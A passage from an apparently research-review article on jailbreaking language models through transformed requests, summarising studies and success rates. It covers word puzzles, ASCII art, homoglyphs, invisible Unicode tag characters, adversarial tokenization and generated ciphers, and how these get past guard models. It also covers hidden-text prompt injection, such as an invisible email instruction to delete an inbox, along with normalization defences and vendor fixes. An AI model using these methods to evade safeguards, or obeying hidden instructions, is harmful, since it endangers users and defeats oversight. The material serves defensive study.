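| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASCII art (ArtPrompt) | 1.2% | 6.7% | 4.8% | 25.4% | 32.5% |
| Position in a list (SATA) | 28.7% | 17.7% | 4.4% | 39.4% | 55.2% |
| Description (SATA) | 54.8% | 54.2% | 26.3% | 57.3% | 27.1% |
| Word puzzle | 96.5% | 86.7% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 74.2% |

ArtPrompt failed on GPT-4.1, but hiding words in other ways still worked. The puzzle figures are for the best of the three formats on each model, and the puzzles hide three to six words, while ArtPrompt usually hides one. The number of hidden words can't explain the whole difference, because puzzles with only one hidden word still reached 63% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a smaller test, while ArtPrompt and both versions of SATA stayed below 10%. Ahn and Lee attribute the puzzles' success to the models'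 reasoning, since a model that solves the puzzle has rebuilt the request itself. The puzzle may also distract the model from the request, which would make this partly a case of competing objectives.

Attackers can also combine masking with encoding. *The TIP of the Iceberg* (2025) presents a benchmark with ten ways of encoding a hidden word, including Morse code, riddles and short programs.

*In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) describes Doublespeak, a method that substitutes words without giving the model a list of the substitutions, unlike Handa and colleagues' cipher. It uses a harmless word in place of a harmful one, both in the request and in some sentences before it, so that the model picks up the new meaning from context. For example, after a few sentences about kneading and slicing a "lamp", a model may understand that a question about baking a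 lamp is about bread. On a scale that rates how specific and convincing the harmful answers are, Doublespeak averaged 31% on GPT-4o, 16% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 74% on Llama 3.3 70B. Plain requests to Llama 3.3 70B averaged 28%.

Yona and colleagues also looked at Llama 3 8B's 32 layers to find out why the attack works. In the early layers, the stand-in still had its ordinary meaning, and it took on the hidden meaning only in later layers. Layer 12, where refusal is easiest to control, came before the change. They therefore suspect that the model checks for harm before the harmful meaning has formed. Something similar could happen with a word that the model has to assemble from a drawing. The measurements cover only 29 requests on which the attack had worked, so they can't show whether the change comes earlier when the model refuses.

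Yona and colleagues told safety teams at several companies about their findings well before publishing. They say they worked with those teams on mitigations but don't report which models changed as a result. For newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, they give individual examples but no success rates.

In 2026, the results depend on the developer. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that many kinds of fixed rewrites had almost no success on those two Claude models. ArtPrompt had practically stopped working on GPT-5.2, but CodeChameleon, which encodes the whole request and wraps it in a program, still succeeded 69% of the time. Word puzzles did best on models from 2025 and earlier, which doesn't show whether they would still work on GPT-5.2 or the newest Claude models.

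## Unicode look-alikes, invisible characters and unusual tokenization

Some transformations barely change how a request looks on screen. They change the characters behind the visible text, or how the model's software splits that text into pieces.

### Code points, glyphs and tokens

Computers store text as numbers. In Unicode, the standard for most modern text, these numbers are called code points. A font supplies the glyph, the shape that a reader sees. Different code points can have practically the same glyph. In most fonts, for example, readers can't tell the Latin *e* (U+0065) from the Cyrillic *е* (U+0435).

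A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a language model works with those tokens rather than the shapes of letters. Llama 3's tokenizer cuts *penguin* into *p* and *enguin*, according to *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025). If someone replaces the Latin *e* with the Cyrillic *е*, the word looks the same, but the token *enguin* no longer matches and the tokenizer has to build the word from other pieces.

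Attackers can exploit this in four ways:

| Change | Effect on *penguin* |
| --- | --- |
| Homoglyph | A look-alike, such as the Cyrillic *е*, replaces a letter |
| Zero-width character | A character that takes up no space separates two letters |
| Hidden text | Invisible characters after the word spell out a message |
| Non-standard split | The characters stay the same, but the tokens become *peng* and *uin* |

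Hidden text usually consists of tag characters or variation selectors. Tag characters are invisible counterparts of ordinary keyboard characters. Unicode introduced them to mark the language of a text, and they are now used mainly in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. Variation selectors choose between versions of the preceding character, such as a plain and a coloured check mark, and have no visible effect after an ordinary letter. There are 256, enough to represent every possible byte. Zero-width characters can also encode hidden text in binary, with eight characters per letter.

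### Who misreads the text

While ciphers and translations mostly exploited weaknesses in the model's own refusal training, look-alike letters, invisible characters and unusual tokenization often exploit differences in how a filter and the main model process the same text. The filter may fail to detect a disguised harmful request while the main model recovers its meaning. Spammers have long used look-alike letters to get past email filters in the same way.

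In other cases, a third party hides an instruction in an email or a web page. The user sees nothing unusual, but an assistant that processes the text may follow the instruction. This is prompt injection, not a jailbreak. The hidden instruction need not be harmful. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* gives the example of an email with invisible text that tells an assistant to delete the inbox. An assistant should do that if the inbox's owner asks, so training it to refuse harmful requests wouldn't solve the problem. Invisibility is also much more useful to this attacker than to a jailbreaking user, who has nobody to hide the text from except a person reviewing the logs.

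### Filters under character changes

In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six input classifiers, known as guard models. They applied twelve types of character change to 78 jailbreak prompts and 476 prompt injections. The table compares how many prompts each guard missed before the changes and, on average, after them.

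| Guard | Jailbreaks missed: before | After | Injections missed: before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 10% | 60% | 41% | 72% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0% | 73% | 0% | 70% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 0% | 92% | 1% | 88% |
| NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect | 13% | 73% | not tested | not tested |
| Protect AI v1 | 1% | 51% | 62% | 77% |
| Protect AI v2 | not tested | not tested | 16% | 20% |

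Meta's and Vijil's guards caught nearly all the prompts in their original form but missed most of them after they were altered. Homoglyphs and zero-width characters were moderately effective, with average success rates between 44% and 76%. Leetspeak and reversed text were more effective. Randomly deleting letters was the least effective, at 27% for injections and 8% for jailbreaks.

Protect AI v2 held up far better than the others. It missed every prompt hidden in an emoji's variation selectors, so its miss rate on the other eleven changes must have averaged about 13%, slightly below its rate on unaltered prompts. A small guard can evidently withstand most of these changes, though Hackett and colleagues don't establish why this one did better.

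The emoji method got every prompt past every guard, but this doesn't show that the attack works on the main model. A guard that can't read the selectors has only an emoji to judge, and the main model may not be able to read them either. *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026), from the security company FireTail, reports that Gemini noticed the odd characters but couldn't decipher them until the testers explained how. An attacker would have to include that explanation in readable text, which a guard could catch. Hackett and colleagues acknowledge that they need better measurements of how well the altered prompts still work.

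The researchers began disclosing the techniques to the guards' makers in February 2024 and finished in April 2025. The paper doesn't report which guards changed as a result.

### Invisible suffixes

*Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested invisible characters by adding a long string of variation selectors to the end of 50 harmful AdvBench questions, which were otherwise left in plain English. The tests covered four open models from 2023 and 2024, and an answer counted as a success only if an AI judge gave it 10 out of 10.

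| Model | Question only | With random selectors | With selectors found by search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna 13B | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 28% | 100% |

A search program chooses the selectors, which carry no hidden message, by changing a few at a time and keeping changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer agreeably. It runs for up to 10,000 steps per search and reuses successful strings on questions where the attack still fails. The method is therefore an adversarial suffix written in invisible characters, and at best a borderline case of a reusable transformation that takes little compute. Adding random selectors requires no search, but it had almost no effect on either Llama model.

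The search also needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. People can't see the added selectors, but a program could easily detect them. The strings contain 800 selectors, or 1,200 for Llama 3.1, and most selectors take up three or four tokens, so a one-line question can be followed by more than 3,000 tokens of invisible characters.

Gao and colleagues also got all four models to abandon a user's task for an attacker's in each of 50 trials. In their published example, only the suffix is invisible. The attacker's instruction is in visible words, so a person could still have noticed the attack.

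### The same text in different tokens

Geh and colleagues kept the characters the same and changed only how the text was split into tokens. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, but a model normally trains on only one of them. They found that small open models could still answer multiple-choice questions in other splits, with accuracy falling gradually as the split moved further from the standard one.

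Unusual tokenization also weakened refusal. On a scale from 0 to 1 for relevant harmful answers, AdvBench requests in their standard form averaged about 0.02 on Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. With splits chosen by a search, the averages rose to 0.28, 0.15 and 0.21. An ordinary adversarial suffix scored only 0.07 on Llama 3. The search makes this another borderline case, although random splits also raised the scores on the one request for which Geh and colleagues report them.

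The same splits also made separate guard models miss more requests, even though the search hadn't targeted those models. Llama Guard missed 3% of the AdvBench requests in the standard split and 16% in the unusual ones. ShieldGemma already missed 53% in the standard split, and this rose to 63% in the unusual ones.

Geh and colleagues' explanation amounts to mismatched generalization, since a word's meaning carries over when the word is split into different tokens, but refusal may not.

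This attack is unusually simple to block. A service can accept only text and do its own tokenizing, so the attacker can't choose the split. If it must accept tokens, it can convert them back to text and retokenize. Geh and colleagues point out that this loses information, because several tokens can stand for the same string. That could matter to someone who needs exact tokens, but it shouldn't let the attack through, since the model would still receive the standard split. Neither measure helps when the attacker runs an open model themselves.

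### Hidden instructions and tools

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) used harmless trivia questions to measure how readily models follow invisible text. Each question had a visible correct answer and a hidden instruction to give a different one. In most conditions, the model also received a hint that mentioned the hidden characters or explained how to decode them. The last two columns combine the results with and without a tool for running Python.

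| Model | No tool | Python tool | Zero-width code | Tag characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17% | 71% | 42% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | 51% | 18% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 49% | 28% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 21% | 21% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |

Without a tool or a hint, no model followed the hidden text more than 1.1% of the time. The tool alone raised this to at most 11%. With both, Claude Opus 4 followed text hidden in tag characters every time. Here too, the attack works only if the model can decode the text, but a tool can provide that ability because a few lines of Python decode the characters exactly.

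An attacker who controls only a web page can't normally add a hint to the system prompt, so the high figures reflect what the models can do more than what usually happens. But the attacker can put a short visible phrase before the hidden text. The security blog Embrace The Red reports that this made its attacks on two coding assistants more reliable.

### Mapping variants to one form

The standard defence is normalization, which converts the many variants of a text to one canonical form before anything reads it. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, give the idea a formal basis. Let α be a function that maps each text to an encoding, and let the classifier g see only the encoding:

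f(x) = g(α(x))

Let B(x) be the set of variants an attacker may use. If α sends everything in B(x) to the same encoding, g must give every variant the same verdict, whatever kind of model it is. Robust accuracy then counts an example as correct only if the system gets all of its variants right:

robust accuracy = E[ min over x̃ in B(x) of 1{f(x̃) = y} ]

where y is the correct label and 1{…} is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

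Jones and colleagues call the two requirements *stability*, meaning that variants share an encoding, and *fidelity*, meaning that texts with different meanings have different encodings. The two conflict, since an α that maps every text to the same encoding is perfectly stable but useless. They applied the idea to typos, where *aut* could come from *at* or *aunt*, so full stability would require giving both words the same encoding. On six language tasks, their best system had an average robust accuracy of 71.3%. A spelling corrector had 35.3% against a simple attack, and training on examples of typos gave 12.2%. The last result suggests that adding a few character tricks to the training data may not be enough to stop them.

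The guarantee covers only variants in B(x), and it ensures that a guard classifies them consistently, even if the classification is wrong. A guard like ShieldGemma that misses a plain request will miss the normalized versions too.

Unicode supplies several ready-made versions of α. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared them as ways of removing hidden watermarks from text. The mildest, NFC, removes almost nothing. NFKC folds fullwidth and mathematical letters into ordinary ones but leaves look-alikes from other scripts unchanged. A stricter mapping, called the skeleton, replaces listed look-alikes with a shared form and, in its full version, deletes zero-width characters. The skeleton combined with NFKC-style folding and a rule for unusual spaces erased the watermarks in all 40 language varieties tested.

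Unicode's list of look-alikes is incomplete. *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning* (Deng, Linsky and Wright, 2020) used image recognition to predict 8,452 more, and a random sample suggested that some were real. Unicode's list was especially sparse for Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters.

### What strict rules cost

A developer could delete every zero-width character from English text and lose little except some emojis, which use joiners to combine several symbols into one. But Arabic and many South and Southeast Asian scripts need the zero-width joiner and non-joiner to control how letters connect, so deleting them can change how a word looks and sometimes what it means.

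Accents and other combining marks are a similar problem. Hackett and colleagues evaded some guards by adding accents to vowels. Removing all accents would undo this, but it would also make the Vietnamese words *ma* (ghost) and *má* (mother) identical. In Hindi, most vowels within a word are combining marks, so removing them would delete much of the text.

The skeleton would damage ordinary Russian, since it swaps several common Cyrillic letters for Latin ones. One solution is to give the skeleton only to the filter and let the main model read the original. Another is to flag words that mix scripts, which catches a Cyrillic *е* in *penguin* and leaves Russian alone. As Nemecek and colleagues note, a strict version of that rule also removes Latin letters embedded in other scripts. Japanese writers often use such letters. Strict rules would often most affect people whose languages already get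 weaker safety training.

### Which companies fixed hidden text

Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, showed in January 2024 that ChatGPT would follow instructions written in tag characters. Another user soon found that Grok did too, according to Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection*. Embrace The Red then reported the behaviour to all the major model developers. Their responses, and those of two companies that build on other developers' models, differed:

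| Company | Response to tag characters | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Removes them before the model reads the text | By 2025 |
| Anthropic | Doesn't intend to fix it in the model, according to Embrace The Red | As of 2025 |
| Google | Declined to fix it in Gemini | October 2025 |
| Sourcegraph | Fixed its coding agent, Amp | Soon after a report on June 14, 2025 |
| Amazon | Fixed its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer | August 8, 2025 |

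Most of the developers had known about the problem for at least 16 months when Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reported that OpenAI was apparently the only one to have fixed it in the model or its API. The account of Anthropic's position comes from Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, not from Anthropic. If Anthropic does not remove tag characters, every company that builds on Claude has to remove them itself, as Sourcegraph apparently did and Amazon at first did not.

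OpenAI's filter would also explain why GPT-5.2 ignored tags in Graves's test, because the tags would never have reached the model. Graves instead suggests differences in tokenizers or training data. GPT-5.2 followed the zero-width code about 70% of the time when it had both a tool and a hint, so whatever stopped the tags didn't stop the zero-width characters.

*ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by vict0ni, describes an attack in which someone sends a calendar invitation with the visible title "Meeting", and Gemini reads it to the recipient as "Meeting. It is optional." Hidden text could also replace the organizer's name and the meeting link. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) reported that Google called the attack social engineering and put the responsibility on users. That is hard to reconcile with the calendar example, which works even if the recipient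 doesn't accept the invitation, so there is no careless action to blame. There appears to be no public record of Google changing its position.

The same research found Grok and DeepSeek vulnerable and ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resistant, according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. Claude's resistance evidently depends on the setting, since Embrace The Red got it to follow instructions hidden in Unicode tag characters inside Amazon Q, though not reliably. When FireTail tested variation selectors in January 2026, only Gemini and Grok followed the hidden text, and Grok needed a second attempt.

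### Can developers fix this completely?

Of the transformations covered so far, these are probably the easiest to fix completely. The Unicode Consortium publishes every code point and attackers can't add new ones, whereas nobody can list every cipher or every way to write a poem. A filter can also remove tag characters without decoding the message they spell. The drawback, AWS notes, is that a few flag emojis turn into plain black flags.

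A single pass may not remove every tag character. Java stores each one as two halves, so deleting one can bring together two stray halves that form another. AWS therefore repeats the deletion until nothing changes. The filter also has to cover variation selectors and zero-width characters, because attackers can switch to any set of characters it doesn't block.

Joiners are the hardest invisible characters to handle, because some languages need them and an attacker can write a message in binary with only two symbols. But Graves's 12-character instruction took 96 zero-width characters in a row, which no ordinary writing contains. A rule that allows single joiners between letters in scripts that use them, and deletes long runs, should stop such messages with little effect on people writing in Persian or Hindi.

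Homoglyphs are harder to eliminate because resemblance is a matter of degree and depends on the font. The fix does not cover leetspeak, reversed words or missing letters. These use ordinary characters, so a filter has to infer the intended words.

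## Transformations generated in unlimited numbers

Unicode has a fixed list of characters, but an attacker can write a program that produces a new cipher for each request. Computer virus writers did something similar with engines that give every copy of a virus a different decoder.

Once someone had found and published Base64 as a jailbreak, a developer could train a model to refuse harmful requests in Base64. A generator can produce encodings that nobody has used before, so the model or filter has to handle those too.

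### Chaining known encodings

One way to build a generator is to combine encodings that already exist. Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, collected 20 text transformations, including Base64, ROT13, Morse code, leetspeak, tripled vowels and several kinds of reversal. All are invertible, apart from small differences such as capitalization, so a program can apply several in a row and then undo them in the opposite order. With three steps, the composition g and its inverse are

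g(s) = f₃(f₂(f₁(s)))

g⁻¹(t) = f₁⁻¹(f₂⁻¹(f₃⁻¹(t)))

| Step | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Plain | feed the cat |
| Reverse the order of the words | cat the feed |
| Apply ROT13 | png gur srrq |
| Apply Base64 | cG5nIGd1ciBzcnJx |

There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to pick three different transformations in order. Some of these make no sense, since a step that works on whole words has to come before Base64. Others are duplicates, because a Caesar shift of 3 and a ROT13 give the same result in either order. The collection also includes reversals of the whole text, of the letters within each word, and of the word order. Applying all three restores the original, so six of the 6,840 sequences leave the request in plain English. That still leaves thousands of useful compositions, and a fourth step raises the total count to 116,280.

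Huang first tried each transformation separately on HarmBench's 320 test requests, using Claude and GPT-4o models from 2024. Many of the transformations did poorly. But on every model, many more requests got through with at least one of the 20 than with the best single transformation, so different transformations must have worked on different requests.

The main attack draws random compositions, up to 25 per request. It succeeded on 83.8% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 87.5% to Claude 3 Haiku, 88.1% to both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and 91.2% to Claude 3 Opus. A single random composition had a low success rate. If every request were equally vulnerable, a rate of 7% to 9% per attempt would be enough to produce these figures. By Huang's estimate, a random composition works about as well as a single transformation, so chaining mostly gives the attacker more attempts. (Handa and colleagues'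 large gain from stacking ciphers on GPT-4o was for their best combination, not a random one.)

The true rates are probably lower, because GPT-4o mini judged the answers without human checks, and the chance of a false positive grows over 25 attempts. In a second paper from the same year, Huang and two co-authors reported that relying on an AI judge alone produced many false positives.

### Ciphers that the model learns from the prompt

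*Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) describes an attack that generates its own ciphers. A program randomly creates a bijection, which is a one-to-one mapping, in this case from letters to other letters or to numbers. The prompt includes examples from which the model learns the mapping, and both the request and the answer are written in the new cipher. If the attempt fails, the program creates another mapping.

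The program can also adjust a cipher's difficulty by changing more or fewer letters. For the two GPT-4o models, the researchers used ciphers that changed eight letters. There are 1,562,275 ways to choose eight letters out of 26 and 14,833 ways to rearrange them so that none stays in place, which gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁰ ciphers. A blocklist of a million ciphers would cover roughly 0.004% of them.

For comparison, Huang and colleagues tried eleven published encodings, including Base64, ROT13, leetspeak, Morse code and ArtPrompt's ASCII art. They counted a request as jailbroken if any of the eleven worked. AdvBench-50 is a set of 50 AdvBench requests.

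| Model | AdvBench-50: published encodings | AdvBench-50: new ciphers | HarmBench: published encodings | HarmBench: new ciphers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20% | 92% | 39.7% | 82.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 94% | 27.8% | 78.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 94% | 20.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6% | 88% | 15.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 66% | 28.1% | 59.1% |

This time people checked every answer that the AI judge had marked as harmful. The new ciphers had between 20 and 47 attempts in most of these tests, which gave them an advantage over eleven encodings. But the two largest gaps in the table are on AdvBench-50, where the ciphers had only six attempts against Claude 3 Opus and nine against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

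### Had developers patched the published encodings?

On Anthropic's two stronger models, the eleven encodings still worked on 21% to 28% of HarmBench requests, although the AdvBench-50 results alone would suggest that Anthropic had patched all of them. Chance can't explain the difference, because if the true rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 20.9%, the probability of no successes in 50 requests would be below one in 100,000.

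The request sets probably explain much of the difference. AdvBench had been public since 2023, and *MetaCipher* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) points out that it repeats some requests with slightly different wording. A model could learn to refuse those few topics very reliably. HarmBench covers more kinds of harm, including requests for copyrighted text, where an attempt to reproduce the text counted as a success. Claude might have answered some of these requests even if they had been written in plain English. The comparison has no figures for plain requests, so the encodings may not account for the full 20.9%.

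The results therefore support only the claim that the two Claude models had learned to refuse familiar harmful requests in familiar encodings, which is narrower than saying the encodings were patched. The new ciphers got 94% of those 50 requests through, so the models had not simply become better at refusing them in any form.

### Are stronger models more exposed?

Handa and colleagues had already argued that better reasoning makes a model vulnerable to ciphers that a weaker one can't read. Huang and colleagues tested the idea by varying the difficulty of their ciphers. The models mostly refused when a cipher changed few letters, and weaker models produced gibberish when it changed too many. The attack worked best in between, and stronger models could handle harder ciphers. In a test with 35 requests and six attempts at each, the stronger model in a family also had the higher peak success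 rate. Gemini models didn't follow the pattern, because the attack on them kept improving as the ciphers got easier.

The proposed explanation is *computational overload*. The model has to translate, work out an answer and check for harm at the same time, and a hard enough cipher leaves too little capacity for the check. Mismatched generalization would instead mean that the model never learned to refuse in that cipher. Under both explanations, a new cipher should work better than a familiar one, so the success of new ciphers doesn't show which is right.

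The larger tests in the same paper support the claim less strongly. GPT-4o was less vulnerable than GPT-4o mini on both request sets, and on HarmBench Claude 3 Opus was less vulnerable than Claude 3 Haiku. The smaller test had only 35 requests, so its results are less certain.

There is better evidence that stronger models can read more ciphers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports that newer frontier models can learn arbitrary ciphers without fine-tuning, while older and smaller ones produce gibberish.

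But a model that can decode a request can also judge whether to answer it. In an example from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), o1 decodes a ROT13 request, identifies the encoding as an attempt to trick it, and refuses. A single example chosen by the developer can't show how reliably o1 refuses encoded requests.

Chen and colleagues tested 21 ciphers on twelve models available in mid-2025, encoding only the incriminating words. For every model without built-in reasoning, at least one cipher worked on more than 93% of the AdvBench requests. The figure was 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model and the most resistant of the twelve. The other reasoning models, except DeepSeek-R1, were also much more resistant than the non-reasoning ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model explicitly decodes the request and then refuses it.

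Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Three Minds, One Legend*, measured decoding and refusal separately on OpenAI's o4-mini. In eight of nine simple ciphers, the model decoded more than 97% of the texts but gave harmful answers to only 16% to 27% of the requests, so it was evidently screening much of what it decoded. The screening was inconsistent, since 81% of the 1,583 requests got a harmful answer in at least one of the nine ciphers.

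One attack stacked up to six ciphers and changed the combination after each failure. It succeeded on 80.8% of requests to o4-mini and 85.6% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Base64, ROT13, leetspeak, a Caesar shift and word reversal each succeeded on between 0% and 16% when used alone. The comparison favors stacking, because the 125 test requests were ones that o4-mini had refused under each cipher used alone. The attack also puts the encoded text inside a story about a novelist, which is closer to role play than to encoding.

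Turning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mode made the attack less successful with one cipher and more successful with two or more. This supports both sides of the argument, because reasoning helped the model refuse a request that was easy to decode but made it more vulnerable to requests that took more work. Greater capability reliably widens the range of ciphers a model can read. Whether it also makes the model less safe depends on how well the model refuses the harmful requests it can now decode, and in these tests it did so much better with simple ciphers than with stacked ones.

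### From endless variants to endless working variants

A generator can produce billions of ciphers, but many of them won't work as jailbreaks. About 5% of the ciphers that change eight letters leave "feed the cat" unchanged, because it contains none of those letters. This happens less often with longer requests, which use more of the alphabet, but a cipher that changes mostly rare letters still hides very little. At the other extreme, some ciphers are too hard for the model to learn.

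Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested how much an attack's settings affect its success rate. They ran 36 versions of the in-context cipher attack on three small open models, varying the number of letters changed and the number of teaching examples. They tried each version once on each of 100 HarmBench requests.

| Model | Average of 36 versions | Best version | Eight letters changed | 13 or more letters changed |
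| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 2–4% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.9% | 81% | 12–23% | 0–28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7% | 17% | 4–8% | 0% |

On all three models, the best version presented a cipher in the prompt but left the request in plain English, much as in SelfCipher.

Maple and colleagues emphasize that trying many versions succeeds on more requests than using only the best one. All 100 requests to Mistral succeeded with at least one of the 36 versions, as did 85 to Qwen and 43 to Llama. But the six versions that changed no letters were enough for 95, 83 and 31 of these, respectively. Real ciphers added only 5, 2 and 12 requests, so most of the apparent variety did not help the attacker on these models. The larger models that Huang and colleagues attacked could learn harder ciphers, so a similar comparison on a current commercial model would be more informative.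 Maple and colleagues left such models out because of the cost.

Variants that work may still share a feature that a defence can learn. An in-context cipher has to be taught in the prompt, and in Huang and colleagues' version a prompt with ten teaching examples is between 25,000 and 50,000 tokens long. A filter could look for this lesson without knowing the cipher. The lesson also contains the key, so a capable enough filter could decode the request.

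Huang and colleagues tested this kind of defence by adding guard models to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and giving them the whole conversation, including the lesson. Without a guard, the attack succeeded on 73.8% of HarmBench requests within six attempts.

| Guard | Effect on the attack's success rate | Harmless requests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | Fell by 9 points | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Fell to nearly zero | 96% |
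| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Fell by 10 points | 0% |

Haiku was useless for judging what the text meant, but it detected the invented ciphers well without any training on them. The paper treats this result as a failure because Haiku also blocked harmless requests, but those were in invented ciphers too, which few people need for ordinary conversation. The test doesn't show how often Haiku would block ordinary prompts. The Sonnet guard missed most of the attacks even though it was as capable as the model it protected, so reading the content was much harder than noticing the cipher.

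Commercial filters seem to react to form as well. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns that Base64 strings, hexadecimal sequences and git commit hashes (the codes that identify versions of a program) can trigger the model's weapons filters, and advises users to explain what such data is for.

The best evidence on how broadly such filters work comes from Zhu and colleagues, who tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them with ciphers, against Anthropic's deployed classifier. They used 25 harmful biology prompts on each of three Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past the classifier, but some complicated ciphers got through between 52% and 92% of the time. These rates count every exchange the classifier let through, even if the model refused. The results don't show whether the classifier decoded the ciphers it caught or flagged them for their appearance.

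## What encoding a request costs in answer quality

An encoded request that gets past both the filter and the model's refusal training may still get a bad answer. When researchers say a jailbreak worked, they may mean that the model didn't refuse, or that its answer was as good as the same model would give without restrictions. If someone asks in Base64 how people bake bread and the model answers but leaves out the flour, a judge that checks only for refusals would count that as a success. The loss in answer quality under a jailbreak is called the jailbreak tax, and if it is large, an unpatched cipher is less dangerous than its success rate suggests.

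### Answers with nothing in them

Yong and colleagues reported a 43% success rate for Scots Gaelic on GPT-4 and printed the opening lines of one alarming answer. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, sent GPT-4 the same request and read three answers in full. All three began much like the original, but they gave only general steps, without the detail needed to carry them out. This test covered a single request, so it doesn't show how many of the other Scots Gaelic answers were equally vague.

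Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests and a score that counts quality as well as refusal:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here *refused* is 1 or 0, and the ratings for how specific and convincing the answer is run from 0 to 1. The team tested 37 jailbreaks, including Base64, ROT13 and translation into four low-resource languages. The two kinds that did well on GPT-4o both use a second model to rework the request or argue for it. *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024), by the same team, reports that the best of the rest averaged only 0.37.

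A low score can come from refusals or from poor answers. To isolate the effect on answer quality, Souly and colleagues applied the jailbreaks to Dolphin, an open model trained not to refuse. In the first version of their paper, they report that Dolphin scored close to zero on requests in Base64, ROT13 and Zulu because it couldn't understand them, another example of the capability floor.

They also applied jailbreaks to harmless questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. GPT-4 got 78% of the plain questions right, but less than 50% in Hmong or Zulu and 35% in ROT13, even counting only the replies that chose one of the options. In the later tests, GPT-4o fell from 75% to below 15% with every version of Base64. Guessing at random among four options would get about 25%, so GPT-4o must often have failed to give a usable answer. Handa and colleagues had found that it decoded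 every Base64 request they tried, so it probably had trouble working on the encoded question or replying in the required form.

Bowen and colleagues describe a "willingness-capabilities tradeoff", in which the jailbreaks that best avoid refusal also reduce answer quality the most. Part of this pattern may come from how they measured willingness. They counted a model as willing if its reply contained no standard refusal phrase, so even gibberish counted as willing. An encoding that only confuses the model would therefore appear to make it more willing and less capable.

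Fine-tuning is another way to reduce the role of refusal. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on harmful examples with a jailbreak built into each one. Training with prompts that stressed helpfulness consistently produced StrongREJECT scores near the maximum, but training with ciphers and low-resource languages did not. The score combines refusal and answer quality, so either could explain the shortfall. But these models had been trained to comply in the same ciphers and languages, so weak answers probably explain a good part of it.

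### Checking answers against a key

StrongREJECT still depends on a judge's opinion of whether an answer is convincing, and few judges know enough to say whether dangerous instructions would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making harmless subjects forbidden. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and marked the answers against a key. They define the tax as

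tax = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀

where A₀ is the original model's accuracy and A₁ is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the tax is one third.

They also tested refusals that a developer had trained into a commercial model. They reworded school mathematics problems to mention crimes and weapons, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 93% of them. As a control, they reworded the problems again around things like unicorns and magic potions, and kept only those that Claude could still solve in that form. On this set, Claude lost up to 26% of its accuracy when jailbroken.

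The loss of accuracy varied enormously between the eight attacks. Filling the prompt with examples of a model complying reduced accuracy very little, while methods in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt reduced it by up to 92% on mathematics. Nikolić and colleagues tested no ciphers, and translation was the only reusable transformation among the eight. On the hardest competition problems, translation reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by more than 40%, from its normal 44.5% to less than 27%.

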